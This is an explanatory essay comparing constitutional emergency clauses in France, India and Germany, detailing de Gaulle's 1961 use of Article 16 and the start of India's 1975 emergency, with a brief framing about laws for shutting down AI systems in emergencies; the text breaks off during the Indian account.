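# How constitutional emergency clauses have worked and been abused: France, India, Germany and the lessons for AI emergency powers

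## What is a constitutional emergency clause, and what counts as abusing it?

A constitutional emergency clause is a provision that gives the government extra powers, or suspends rights, during a declared crisis such as a war, an insurrection or a flood. While the crisis lasts, power moves from the legislature and the courts to the executive. Police may gain the right to search homes without a warrant, ministers may censor the press and ban meetings, and a president may issue decrees on matters that normally need an act of parliament. Some clauses also let a government delay elections, according to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. Clauses typically also include safeguards, such as a vote of the legislature, review by courts or an expiry date for the powers.

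The emergency clauses of France, India and Germany show how well such safeguards work. President Charles de Gaulle used Article 16 of the French constitution in 1961. Indira Gandhi's government ruled India under Article 352 from 1975 to 1977. West Germany added a long emergency chapter to its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1968, but no government has declared the state of defence it provides for. Anyone drafting a law that would let a government shut down AI systems in an emergency has to settle the same questions as these clauses: what counts as an emergency, who declares it, who can refuse, and when the power ends.

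People have long disagreed about whether to write such powers down at all. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that the dangers to nations are infinite, and that "no constitutional shackles can wisely be imposed" on the power that must meet them. Most constitution-makers have since decided that a government will act in a crisis anyway and had better do so within stated limits. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report in their book *State of Emergency* that nine in ten constitutions now contain an emergency clause. France adopted the first modern one in 1795, Spain and then Latin America copied it, and 171 countries had one by 2013. Only seventeen countries have ever dropped their clause, usually after a coup or a communist takeover, and all but Austria later restored it.

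Governments use these clauses often. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. At the beginning of May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency.

Emergency clauses vary widely in how detailed they are. Horváth (2025), in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, compared forty European texts and found that two, those of Bosnia and Herzegovina and of Monaco, do not mention emergencies, and another eleven mention them only in passing. Germany's is among the six with the fullest rules. Even where a constitution has few rules on emergencies, ordinary statutes can give the government powers to deal with them. France's *état d'urgence*, a regime separate from Article 16, rests on an act of parliament. A government can therefore meet a crisis with ordinary laws, without the safeguards of the emergency clause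 ever applying.

### The parts of a clause

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of Bjørnskov and Voigt's book, breaks every emergency clause down into six questions, from the conditions for an emergency to the powers it confers. This section uses eight parts instead, which helps in judging safeguards. Unless otherwise cited, the figures below come from that chapter.

The trigger is the condition that must exist before anyone may declare an emergency. In 2017, war or aggression appeared in 48.6% of clauses, internal security in 38.8% and disaster in 37.6%. Only 6.9% had mentioned disaster in 1950. About a quarter include "general danger", a phrase that a government can stretch to fit almost any difficulty. Even a small change of wording can widen the trigger. The draft of India's clause referred to war or "domestic violence". In August 1949, the chairman of the Drafting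 Committee had "domestic violence" replaced with "external aggression" and "internal disturbance" to cover more situations.

Someone must then decide that the trigger exists and make the declaration, the formal act that brings the powers into force. The head of state may declare an emergency under 81% of clauses, up from 59% in 1950. About a quarter of nineteenth-century constitutions let parliament declare one, compared with about 8% in 2000, according to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *State of Emergency*.

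Legislative confirmation means that an emergency cannot begin or continue unless the legislature votes for it. In 2017, 56% of emergency clauses required approval from someone other than whoever declared the emergency, most often one or both chambers of the legislature. Of 522 past and present constitutions in the Comparative Constitutions Project's count, 252 either required no approval or did not specify any.

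A time limit is a date on which the powers end unless someone renews them. The Roman Republic set the limit at six months. Today 35.9% of clauses set a period and require the legislature to approve any extension, roughly double the share in 1979. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each renewal require a larger majority than the last, so that an ever smaller minority can end the emergency.

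Emergency powers range from "all powers necessary" to long itemised lists. Seven in ten clauses allow the government to suspend rights, a share that has hardly changed since 1950. Limits on these powers have become more common. By 2010 almost 26% of constitutions named rights that a government may not suspend or restrict even in an emergency, up from about 5% in 1979. Some also protect institutions, and 15% forbid dissolving the legislature, which no clause written before 1950 did. Presidents have used dissolution to remove the body meant to oversee them.

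Judicial review is the power of a court to decide whether an emergency declaration or a measure taken under it is lawful. Bjørnskov and Voigt know of no data set that tracks it over time. Scholars disagree about its value. Some take the traditional view that speed comes first and that judges should wait until the danger has passed. Ackerman and the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus point out that courts have restrained governments poorly during emergencies.

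The last part is the power to end the emergency. There is an obvious reason to give it to someone other than the person exercising the emergency powers, but many clauses do not.

### Three texts compared

The table gives the French and Indian clauses as they stood when each country used them, and the West German clauses as first adopted. The French wording comes from Legislationline's *Constitution of the French Republic* (1958). For India, Constitution of India's *Proclamation of Emergency* prints the 1950 text beside today's, and the Ministry of External Affairs' *Emergency Provisions* records each later amendment in footnotes. An official translation of the German text is on the website of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The Bundestag is the elected chamber of the German parliament, and the Bundesrat represents the states, or Länder.

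| Part | France, Article 16 (1958) | India, Articles 352–359 (as of June 1975) | Germany, Articles 115a–115l (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Grave and immediate threat to institutions, independence, territory or treaty commitments, and an interruption in the working of the constitutional authorities | President "satisfied" that war, external aggression or internal disturbance threatens security; imminent danger is enough | Armed attack on federal territory, or the imminent threat of one |
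| Who declares | President, after consulting the prime minister, the presidents of both chambers and the Constitutional Council | President | Bundestag with the Bundesrat's consent, on the government's application |
| Who confirms | Nobody | Both houses within two months, by simple majority | The declaring vote itself needs two-thirds of votes cast and a majority of all Bundestag members |
| Time limit | None | None after the houses approve | No fixed date |
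| Powers | The measures that "these circumstances" demand | Central government directs the states and makes laws in their fields; freedoms such as speech and assembly no longer bind the state | Chancellor commands the forces; federation makes laws in the Länder's fields; up to four days' detention where no judge could act sooner |
| What stays untouchable | Parliament sits by right; president may not dissolve the National Assembly; no list of rights | No right exempt: president may suspend access to the courts for any fundamental right | Constitutional Court's status and functions; no dissolution of the Bundestag; emergency parliament may not amend the Basic Law |
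| Who reviews | Constitutional Council gives an opinion on each measure; no court has an express power to decide | Text silent until August 1975, when an amendment excluded the courts | Constitutional Court |
| Who can end it | Text silent, so in effect the president | President, by a new proclamation | Bundestag with the Bundesrat's consent, at any time |

None of the three clauses sets a date on which a confirmed emergency must end. The German clause comes closest, since it requires the state of defence to end "without delay" once its conditions no longer exist. In France, even the powers are open-ended. *Les pouvoirs exceptionnels définis par l'article 16 de la Constitution* describes them as the whole of legislative and executive power. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that the constitution does not explain what they consist of. Members of parliament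 gained the right in 2008 to ask the Constitutional Council, after thirty days, whether the conditions still exist.

The one real check in India's emergency clause was that both houses had to approve the proclamation within two months. After that, the constitution never required them to vote on it again, and it protected no rights during the emergency. Constitution of India's *Suspension of the enforcement of the rights conferred by Part III* summarises the debate of August 1949, in which one member proposed an amendment to protect habeas corpus, the procedure that makes the state justify holding a prisoner. The Assembly rejected it.

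Germany's drafters remembered Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which had let a president rule by decree, and they gave the legislature control of both the start and the end of an emergency. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a Joint Committee of Bundestag and Bundesrat members takes over. It has 48 seats today, 32 from the Bundestag and 16 from the Bundesrat, as the Bundesrat's *The Joint Committee pursuant to Article 53 a Basic Law* explains. It was smaller in 1968 because its size, according to the Bundestag's *The Joint Committee*, follows the number of Länder, which rose with reunification. The entry for judicial review needs a caveat, because a court that keeps all its powers may still defer to the government on whether an attack is imminent. In a case about the stationing of allied forces, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December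 1984* left assessments of foreign and defence policy to the government unless they are manifestly arbitrary.

### Three forms of abuse

Abuse here means declaring an emergency when the clause's conditions have not been met, keeping it in force after the danger has passed, or using its powers for purposes other than dealing with that danger.

Suppose a constitution allows a state of emergency in case of armed revolt. A prime minister who is about to lose a vote of confidence calls a dockers' strike a revolt and declares an emergency. The condition for an emergency was never met, so everything done under the declaration is illegitimate from the first day.

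Suppose a river floods a province and the government rightly declares an emergency. The water is gone in three weeks. Eighteen months later, ministers are still governing the province by decree because they find it quicker than asking the assembly. The abuse began when the danger ended, but the exact day can be hard to identify because a government can always argue that the danger might return.

In the last case, an epidemic is real and still spreading. The government uses its power to ban gatherings to forbid a march against a mining contract, but it allows football matches. The abuse is visible only in the particular measure, since the declaration and its length are both justified. *State of Emergency* gives a harsher example from history. Soon after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, he used a hurricane as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial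 law, which helped him secure a rule that lasted for decades.

These forms of abuse often occur together, since a government that wants to keep its powers will look for reasons to do so, but they call for different safeguards. A confirming vote or a court can catch a missing trigger at the outset. A time limit is the natural remedy for prolongation, and the remedy for diverted powers is to have someone examine individual measures while they are in force. International IDEA's *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021) classifies the risks differently, treating "permanent" emergencies as one risk and abuse and opportunism as another.

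A measure can also be excessive without being an abuse in this sense. A frightened government may close every school in the country because of an outbreak in one city, intending only to stop the disease. Under the IFES's *COVID-19* guide, which draws on the United Nations' General Comment 29 on emergencies, measures should be proportional, non-discriminatory, temporary and limited in geographic and material scope. The school closures fail that standard, and such a failure is often the first visible sign that a government is using a power for some other purpose, as with the march and the football matches.

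Abuse also differs from illegality. *State of Emergency* counts an emergency as unconstitutional if the declaration breaks the constitution's rules, if the government exceeds the powers the clause gives it, or if the emergency outlasts its maximum term. Using a similar test, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful. That figure is a poor measure of abuse. Where a clause sets no maximum term, as in France, a government can prolong an emergency for years without breaking a rule about its length. A cabinet that forgets a required consultation during a severe flood, on the other hand, has acted unlawfully without abusing its powers.

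### When a safeguard has held

A safeguard worked if it stopped, shortened or narrowed a use of emergency power that would otherwise have continued. This test is demanding because it requires some evidence of what the government would have done without the safeguard. A court order that frees prisoners meets it. So does a vote requirement that leads ministers to drop a planned extension because they expect to lose.

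A government can follow an emergency procedure without being restrained by it. Suppose parliament must renew an emergency every ninety days, and the government has locked up the opposition's leaders. If its majority votes for renewal eight times in a row, the emergency lasts about two years and the safeguard has failed, even though every vote followed the rules. Consultation also fails as a safeguard if the president then does exactly as planned. If a court condemns a detention years after the prisoner went home, the judgment may compensate the prisoner and perhaps deter the next government, but it comes too late to shorten the detention.

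Sometimes the government removes a safeguard before it can be used. During India's emergency, on 1 August 1975, the Thirty-eighth Amendment barred every court from questioning the validity of a proclamation or its continuation. The *Statement of Objects and Reasons* (1975), which the law minister H. R. Gokhale signed, acknowledged that challenges to the proclamation were already before the courts and called such litigation a "waste of public time and money". Parliament took the question away from the courts while those cases were pending, so it would be wrong to record that review of the proclamation had failed at that point.

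Some safeguards have never been tested, including most of those West Germany enacted in 1968. The two-thirds vote required to declare a state of defence may have discouraged governments from declaring one. It may equally be that no attack ever threatened, or that ordinary statutes were enough for the crises that did come. Non-use is consistent with all of these explanations, so it is not by itself evidence that the safeguards work.

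## Why did France's exceptional powers of 1961 outlast the revolt they were meant to stop?

France has used Article 16 once, when President de Gaulle invoked it on 23 April 1961, the day after a group of retired generals took control of Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, yet he kept the exceptional powers until 29 September. He could because the article had no time limit and left the president to judge when the danger had passed. The other institutions either had no say in when the powers should end or concluded that they had none.

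### What the 1958 text required

The powers can be triggered only when there is a grave and immediate threat and, at the same time, the regular functioning of the constitutional authorities has been interrupted (*interrompu* in the French text). A bombing campaign that leaves ministers and deputies free to work could meet the first condition without meeting the second.

The president must consult others, including the Constitutional Council, before acting, but none of them has a veto. The president names three of the Council's nine members, and the presidents of the two chambers of parliament name three each. In 1961 the Council's main job was to keep parliament from legislating in fields that the constitution reserved for the government.

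While Article 16 is in force, Parliament meets automatically and the president may not dissolve the National Assembly. The president's measures must also aim to give the constitutional authorities the means to resume their work "in the shortest time". Chevallier (1962), in *L'article 16 de la Constitution Française*, a legal study finished about a month after the powers ended, read that phrase as an implied time limit, under which a president should use Article 16 only to make it unnecessary. But he accepted that nobody could fix the end date in advance, and he thought only the president was qualified to say when it had come.

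### The revolt and the invocation

France had been fighting an independence movement in Algeria since 1954. In January 1961 de Gaulle put Algerian self-determination to a referendum. It won 75% of the vote in mainland France and 69% in Algeria, according to *非常措置権発動のための必要条件* (Minamino 南野, 2002), a Japanese commentary on the Constitutional Council's opinion. Some settlers and soldiers who opposed independence formed the OAS, a secret armed organisation that turned to terrorism. In the early hours of 22 April four retired generals, Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud, Raoul Salan and André Zeller, led a revolt in Algiers.

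The rebels locked up the highest civil and military officials in Algeria, along with a member of the government, and began issuing orders that only parliament or ministers could lawfully issue. They openly intended to take power in the whole country.

De Gaulle turned first to ordinary law. Two decrees dated 22 April put a state of emergency (*état d'urgence*) into force under the existing statute. On the same day he wrote to the Constitutional Council about possibly using Article 16, and on 23 April it replied that the conditions for doing so existed. He met the prime minister and the presidents of the two chambers, then told the nation that evening that he would take, "if need be directly", whatever measures the circumstances seemed to him to demand. Chevallier recalled that people in mainland France took the news calmly and that most newspapers reported it without protest.

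Little of the revolt remained after April. Chevallier, who generally defended de Gaulle's use of Article 16, thought it obvious that the government could function normally once the insurgents had surrendered.

### What de Gaulle did with the powers

De Gaulle took sixteen general decisions under Article 16. Senator Marcilhacy counted eighteen in his 1961 bill to repeal the article (*Proposition de loi constitutionnelle tendant à abroger l'article 16*) because he included the decisions that opened and closed the period. The table, which draws its details from Chevallier's list, groups the main decisions and shows what happened to each when the powers ended.

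| Date (1961) | Measure | After 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | *État d'urgence* continues until further decision | In force until 15 July 1962 |
| 24 April | House arrest and internment for anyone taking part in subversion or encouraging it | In force until 15 July 1962 |
| 24 and 25 April | Dismissal of officials and soldiers who took part | Not among the measures kept |
| 24 April | Police custody rises from five days to fifteen | Not among the measures kept |
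| 26 April and 17 June | New rules on the posting of judges serving in Algeria | Not among the measures kept |
| 27 April | High Military Tribunal to try the leaders and their accomplices | Continues, in amended form, until parliament sets an end date |
| 27 April | Bans on publications that support subversion | In force until 15 July 1962 |
| 3 May | Military Tribunal for defendants not sent to the higher court | Continues, in amended form, until parliament sets an end date |
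| 4 May | Special rules of criminal investigation for offences linked to events in Algeria | In force until 15 July 1962 |
| 7 June | Removal of military personnel; faster promotion for others | Not among the measures kept |
| 8 June | Removal of police officials, for three months | On 8 September de Gaulle had moved the deadline to 31 December |

The internment measure shows how an existing power can spread to new targets. An ordinance of October 1958 had allowed the authorities to confine people who were dangerous because they helped the Algerian independence fighters. De Gaulle extended it to people on the opposite side, who had joined or encouraged the generals' subversion. This was preventive detention, meaning imprisonment without trial for what a person might do.

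On 29 September, the day he gave up the powers, de Gaulle decided which measures would survive. Chevallier accepted the military courts, since they would have no work left once they finished their cases. He thought using Article 16 to extend the *état d'urgence* was a technical mistake, because ordinary legislation already allowed for it. He condemned the other three measures, on internment, publications and criminal procedure, because they took away people's guarantees against the state, which only parliament can do in normal times. He wrote that the government should have put bills to parliament, even if parliament would have passed them easily.

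Internment continued in 1962. *TC 16 novembre 1964 Clément* concerns a man whom the interior minister ordered to a guarded camp at Saint-Maurice-l'Ardoise on 13 February 1962, and then to a hospital on 5 May. Clément sued the state for arbitrary internment, and the dispute reached the Tribunal des conflits, which decides whether civil or administrative judges hear a case. De Gaulle had kept the internment measure in force through both dates, although the minister may have relied on another law.

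The dates of de Gaulle's decisions are some evidence of how long he needed the powers. He took ten of the sixteen decisions by 4 May, within twelve days of invoking the article, and another four in June. Between 17 June and 8 September, almost twelve weeks, he took none. The two September decisions only extended or ended his earlier measures.

### The Constitutional Council's opinion

The Council must give a reasoned opinion on whether the conditions for Article 16 exist, and the opinion must be published. The president can disregard it, but Chevallier considered it a strong guarantee because he could not imagine a president defying an unfavourable opinion that the whole country could read.

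In April 1961 the Constitutional Council gave an opinion in favour of using Article 16, but the opinion also weakened the condition for using it. Article 16 requires that the regular functioning of the authorities has stopped. The Council wrote that, because of the rebellion, the authorities "cannot function in a regular way", which is a much weaker test. Strictly speaking, constitutional government had stopped only in Algeria. In Paris, ministers were issuing decrees, and parliament was about to open its spring session on 25 April.

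The Council could have kept the condition strict and still approved the invocation by noting that the interruption covered one part of the territory. Chevallier thought that it chose the looser wording on purpose. The choice mattered later, when the army was back under control but the OAS was still setting off bombs. Terrorism had not stopped the government or parliament from working, but one could argue that they were not working "in a regular way" under such a threat. Chevallier named this reading and the terrorism itself as the two possible reasons de Gaulle prolonged the powers.

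After its first opinion, the Council continued to advise on each measure, but in private. The law on its procedure requires publication only of its opinion on whether the conditions for using the powers are met. Chevallier wanted the later advice published too. He speculated that this advice might explain why the measures stayed closely tied to the revolt, but admitted that without publication nobody would ever know. The Council had no part in deciding when the powers should end. According to *N°8 Revue de droit bilingue Point 23* (2022), its role in 1961 was merely consultative and confirmed the general view that the Fifth Republic had given it a minor part.

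### A parliament that could meet but not act

For the first three months, parliament sat in its ordinary spring session. De Gaulle told it on 25 April that it should go on passing laws and supervising the government as usual, except on measures taken under Article 16.

The chambers adjourned on 22 July. In late August, members wanted to return to discuss farmers' problems, and the presidents of the chambers called the Senate for 5 September and the Assembly for 12 September. Since no ordinary session was open, they relied on the right to meet under Article 16. De Gaulle objected in a letter to the prime minister on 31 August. He would not prevent the meeting, and members could discuss agriculture while the government listened. But he would treat any resulting legislation as unconstitutional, and he approved of the government's plan to take no part in passing any.

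On 12 September, seventy-two deputies tabled a motion of censure, which brings down the government if the Assembly adopts it. The Assembly's bureau, its governing committee, referred the question of whether they could do so to the Assembly's president, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, who asked the Constitutional Council. The Council replied on 14 September that this was not one of the cases in which the constitution allowed it to rule or advise.

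Chaban-Delmas ruled the motion inadmissible on 19 September. He reasoned as follows:

- In normal times the Assembly can overthrow the government, but it runs the risk that the president will dissolve it.
- Article 16 forbids dissolution, so deputies would keep the power without the risk.
- No constitutional text lays down how parliament and government should deal with each other while Article 16 is in force. Article 5 makes the president the guardian of the constitution, so it is for him to settle the rules.
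- According to the president's letter, parliament cannot pass laws outside its normal sessions. The government therefore cannot use its own weapon, which is to stake its survival on a bill and dare the Assembly to bring it down.
- To keep the balance, the Assembly must give up its power of censure outside those sessions too.

The drafters had banned dissolution to protect the Assembly from a president with exceptional powers. The ruling used that ban as a reason to deny deputies their main means of resisting his government. It also rested on de Gaulle's April message and August letter, so his own view of Article 16 determined what parliament could do while he was using it. Chevallier agreed with the result and with the reading of Article 5. But he acknowledged that it made the president judge in his own cause, and wrote that the whole system depended on one man's conscience and integrity.

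Parliament could still try the president for high treason, but this extreme remedy was hardly a practical way to shorten an emergency when the only objection was that it had lasted too long.

Even so, parliament may have influenced when the powers ended. Chaban-Delmas's ruling covered only meetings outside the normal sessions, and the autumn session would open on 3 October. If Article 16 had still been in force then, the Assembly could have censured the government without fear of dissolution, at least over matters unrelated to the revolt. De Gaulle gave up the powers four days earlier. Chevallier was certain that unrest in parliament had influenced him, and the timing is consistent with that. But de Gaulle gave no reasons in the decision of 29 September, and in his address of 2 October he said only that the alarm seemed to have faded. Parliament's right to meet is the only check that may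 have shortened the emergency, and the evidence that it did is circumstantial.

### What the courts would review

The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled on Article 16 on 2 March 1962, five months after the powers had ended. Rubin de Servens and several others had challenged the decision of 3 May 1961 that set up the Military Tribunal. The case still mattered because de Gaulle had kept the tribunal in place with no end date. *La justiciabilité des actes de l'administration*, Guillaumin's collection of materials for an administrative law course, reproduces the short judgment, *Rubin de Servens*.

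The Council of State classed the decision to invoke Article 16 as an act of government, a political decision that French courts refuse to review. It would not assess whether the invocation was lawful or how long the powers lasted. The refusal to review their duration mattered more, because hardly anyone disputed that there had been a revolt in April, but many people doubted that the danger still justified the powers in August.

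Whether the Council of State could review a measure taken under the powers depended on the measure's subject. Article 34 of the French constitution lists the matters that require a law passed by parliament, including criminal procedure and the creation of new kinds of court, and Article 37 leaves the rest to government regulation. Under Article 16, the president can act in both areas. Setting up the Military Tribunal and fixing its procedure fell under Article 34, so the Council treated the decision as a legislative act. It had no power to review legislation, so it dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

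The Council of State's reasoning left room for a challenge to regulatory measures, which a government could take by decree in normal times. The judges did not have to decide the point, because no such measure was before them. They later agreed to review individual decisions. In *Le Conseil d'État face aux circonstances exceptionnelles*, Massot (2013) describes the *d'Oriano* case, which arose from the removal of military personnel and was decided on 23 October 1964, three years after the emergency. De Gaulle's decision had allowed such removals "notwithstanding" any contrary law or regulation. The Council held that this wording did not expressly abolish an officer's right to know and answer the case against him, and that the circumstances of the time did not justify abolishing it.

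This arrangement gives people the least protection against the measures that affect them most. A dismissed officer can challenge the procedure in his own case before an administrative judge. But the president can also create a new criminal court and write its rules, and no administrative judge will review those decisions, because in normal times they would have required a law.

A case from the same year shows how much depended on the legal basis. In April 1962 French voters approved a law that let the president take measures to apply the Évian agreements (the government's declarations of 19 March 1962), which ended the war in Algeria. De Gaulle used it on 1 June to create another special military court, which sentenced several members of the OAS to death. Their lawyers went to the Council of State, with an execution due the day after the hearing. On 19 October, in the *Canal* judgment (reproduced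 in the Revue générale du droit), the Council of State annulled the ordinance that had created the court. According to Massot, the judges treated the ordinance as a regulatory act, even though it dealt with matters reserved for legislation, because parliament had not ratified it. They found that the court's procedure, and above all the lack of any appeal, broke general principles of criminal law in ways the circumstances did not require.

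De Gaulle had created both courts, thirteen months apart, to try people who had taken up arms to keep Algeria French. The Council of State declined to review the court created under Article 16, but in *Canal* it struck down the other, which had a different legal basis. *Canal* is a clear example of a safeguard that worked. Parliament later ratified the ordinance that had set up the second court, but the condemned men had escaped execution. De Gaulle was furious and planned to reform the Council of State, but the decrees of July 1963 left its judicial powers largely intact.

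### Restraint or abuse?

De Gaulle's defenders can point out that he made little use of his powers. Article 16 allowed him to legislate on anything the crisis required, and Chevallier found that all of the general decisions dealt with the consequences of the revolt. He did not use the emergency to rewrite the administration of Algeria by decree. The government often used ordinary statutes where they were sufficient. Parliament passed laws until late July, the press criticised the president, and he gave up the powers without a court or a vote forcing him to. De Gaulle made much the same case on 2 October, saying that he had been able to confine the exceptional powers to a narrow field.

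Marcilhacy disagreed, and his bill reached the Senate on 3 October, four days after the powers ended. He acknowledged the argument that their use had been moderate and even "paternal", but did not think this mattered. He argued that Article 16 had been useless because the public authorities had been able to do their work throughout a period that was agitated but normal. Its use, he said, had also shown the country that one man could take over the power to command and to legislate when no real peril existed. He would have accepted such powers only in a foreign war with an invasion of French territory.

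He overstated his case about the opening days. In April armed rebels controlled Algiers, held the state's senior officials there, and said they meant to take over the rest of the country. On a strict reading the second condition was doubtful even then, since the authorities in Paris were still working, but the threat was clearly the kind the article is meant for.

Marcilhacy has the stronger argument about how long the powers lasted, and de Gaulle's own letter of 31 August supports it. De Gaulle wrote that the situation had already been "much less tense" when the chambers adjourned on 22 July, and he denied that a pressing national peril was the reason for their return in September. He wanted to show that the chambers should not legislate outside their normal session. But the exceptional powers depended on a grave and immediate threat, and he kept them for another month.

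There were two arguments for keeping the powers after the revolt ended, both weak. OAS terrorism was real, and de Gaulle himself narrowly escaped an attempt on his life, but ordinary law already provided for an *état d'urgence* against terrorism. De Gaulle also wanted time to punish the rebels and bring the army and police back under control, but the military courts could continue after the emergency ended, as the decision of 29 September proved. Even Chevallier, who concluded that de Gaulle's interpretation of the article was valid overall, wrote that de Gaulle had prolonged the powers abnormally, and expected that the prolongation would probably not count as a precedent for this reason.

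De Gaulle abused the powers by prolonging them after the danger that justified them had passed. The effects were mild compared with what the powers allowed, though less so for the people interned or tried before special courts. The prolongation was also not clearly unlawful, because Article 16 set no end date. The measures stayed narrow largely because of de Gaulle's own choices, and another president with the same text might have chosen differently.

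### The 2008 reform

In 1993 a committee under the jurist Georges Vedel recommended keeping Article 16 and adding safeguards, but the safeguards were not adopted at the time. A commission under the former prime minister Édouard Balladur returned to the idea in 2007, as *Cinquante ans d'évolution constitutionnelle en France* recounts. Parliament added safeguards in July 2008 as part of a broad revision of the constitution. In Congress, the joint sitting of the two chambers, the revision won 539 votes, one more than it needed.

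Under the new paragraph, once the exceptional powers have lasted thirty days, the president of either chamber, sixty deputies or sixty senators may ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions for using them still exist. After sixty days the Council must examine the question without being asked, and it may do so again at any time afterwards.

If the 2008 rules had applied in 1961, they would have allowed a referral from 23 May and required a review on 22 June, more than three months before de Gaulle gave up the powers. Enough deputies would probably have supported a referral, since 72 signed the censure motion in September. It is much less certain that the review would have ended the emergency. The Council would have applied the same two conditions, and it had already accepted that the second holds whenever the authorities cannot function "in a regular way". Bombs were still going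 off in June, so it could have given the same answer then. If it had followed the article's actual wording, which the 2008 reform did not change, it would have had to find that the authorities' functioning was no longer interrupted.

The reform has other gaps. It has no effect during the first thirty days, when de Gaulle took ten of his sixteen decisions. The review concerns only whether the conditions persist, so it would not cover a particular ban or internment order. The reform also does not address measures that a president keeps in force after giving up the powers, as de Gaulle did in September 1961. It still sets no fixed date on which the powers lapse unless renewed.

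The legal force of the Council's answer is also open to dispute. The amended article calls it a public opinion (*avis public*) and has no rule for what happens if the president disagrees. *Cinquante ans d'évolution constitutionnelle en France* calls it a decision, which suggests that it is binding. If it is only an opinion, its force is political. As Chevallier argued of the first opinion, a president who defied it would have to do so publicly. That might well be enough to restrain a president who needs parliament and public support, but it would be a weaker restraint on one who had already decided to do without them.

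No president has invoked Article 16 since 1961, so nobody has tested any of this, and the Council of State has had no occasion to reconsider its refusal to examine how long the powers last. It has, however, changed its approach to the ordinary *état d'urgence*. In the 1950s it had very limited control over such measures, but Massot reports that in a case following the riots of 2005 it agreed to review fully both the use of that law and the measures taken under it.

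### Calls to repeal or extend emergency powers

Some deputies want to abolish Article 16 altogether. In early 2026, an amendment at the Assemblée nationale called it useless and dangerous, on the grounds that its terms are vague and that there is no control before a president uses it. An amendment from the previous legislature, between 2022 and 2024, had made the same argument in almost the same words. Both also claimed that other European Union countries have no such article, citing Germany. That is true only in the sense that Germany's much fuller emergency rules do not give all powers to one person.

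Others think France needs stronger emergency law. *Le régime d'exception dans la crise majeure*, an essay Le Grand Continent published in April 2026, called for an "augmented state of emergency" to meet contemporary threats it described as extremely grave.

In September a small website published infopremière's *Macron pourrait-il invoquer la menace qui pèse sur la France pour perturber* (2026), a piece on whether President Emmanuel Macron could use Article 16 to disrupt the 2027 presidential election. The piece is speculation and isn't evidence of a plan, but the scenario shows a weakness in the 2008 reform. A president could do a good deal to interfere with an election in the thirty days before anyone may ask the Constitutional Council to review whether the emergency powers are still justified.

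## How did India's government use Article 352 to rule by emergency from 1975 to 1977?

India's emergency lasted almost 21 months, four times as long as de Gaulle's. Article 352 required the approval of both houses of parliament, a safeguard that France's Article 16 lacked, and both houses gave it within a month. By then Indira Gandhi's government had jailed opposition leaders and censored the press. It then used its parliamentary majority to bar the courts from ruling on one question after another.

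### What Article 352 allowed

Article 352 let the president declare an emergency once "satisfied" that the grounds for one existed. India's president is largely ceremonial and acts on the advice of ministers, so in practice the prime minister had to be satisfied. The constitution did not define "internal disturbance", the loosest of the grounds, which remained in Article 352 until the 44th Amendment of 1978.

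Some members of the Constituent Assembly saw danger in the clause. On 2 August 1949, according to the summary on the website Constitution of India, one member proposed that the president should act only "upon the advice of his council of ministers". Another replied that parliament's approval was protection enough. A third, who wanted to treat internal disturbance separately from war, asked what a president might do "even acting within the four walls of the Constitution" (Constituent Assembly of India, *Constituent Assembly Debates On 2 August, 1949 Part II*, 1949). The Assembly made neither change, though the final text gave parliament two months to approve a proclamation instead of the draft's six.

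The emergency that India declared in 1971 for a war with Pakistan was still in force in June 1975, although the war had ended in December 1971, because an approved proclamation needed no further vote. A year earlier, in a case under the preventive detention law, the Supreme Court had heard an argument that there was no longer a real emergency. Justice V. R. Krishna Iyer dismissed this as a political question, writing that "the appeal should be to the polls and not to the courts". The Lok Sabha's *Constitution (Thirty-ninth Amendment) Bill* (1975) records that the law minister, H. R. Gokhale, later read this passage to parliament with approval.

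A proclamation affected rights in two ways, which the official reasons printed in the Gazette of India's *The Constitution (Thirty-eighth Amendment) Act, 1975* (1975) set out:

- Article 358 worked automatically. While any proclamation was in force, Article 19, which protects freedoms such as speech, assembly and movement, no longer limited what the state could do.
- Article 359 needed a further order from the president, naming particular rights. People then lost the right to ask any court to enforce them.

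Article 358 had therefore kept Article 19 suspended since 1971, and the government could have issued an Article 359 order under the old proclamation. The 1975 proclamation added little legally. It probably served a mainly political purpose, since a proclamation about Pakistan was a poor justification for arresting Indian politicians.

### From the Allahabad judgment to the proclamation

On 12 June 1975 the Allahabad High Court annulled Gandhi's 1971 election to parliament. The judge, Jagmohanlal Sinha, found that she had used the help of a serving official, Yashpal Kapur, and that state officers had arranged platforms and power for loudspeakers at her rallies. He rejected allegations that her agents had given voters liquor and clothing, according to *Fifty Years Of The Emergency* (Bhatt, 2025). The ruling barred her from elected office for six years.

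Gandhi appealed. On 24 June Krishna Iyer, the judge who had deferred to the government over the 1971 emergency, suspended the judgment only in part. Gandhi could remain prime minister and attend parliament but could not vote there. Opposition leaders prepared a national campaign to make her resign.

The next evening, Indira Gandhi held a meeting at her residence. Delhi's lieutenant governor, Krishan Chand, later said that the night's detentions carried out a decision she made there, according to Republic World (2023). President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed signed the proclamation around midnight. According to the historian Gyan Prakash's *Emergency Chronicles*, he then "swallowed a tranquilizer and went to bed".

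The Cabinet met at six the next morning and approved the emergency proclamation, which the president had already signed. At eight, Gandhi told the country by radio that there was nothing to panic about. Goyal writes in *When the Cabinet approved Emergency* that the home secretary, the head of the Intelligence Bureau and even the law minister had learned of the proclamation only that day. His account is an extract from a memoir that is hostile to Gandhi and draws on the later official inquiry.

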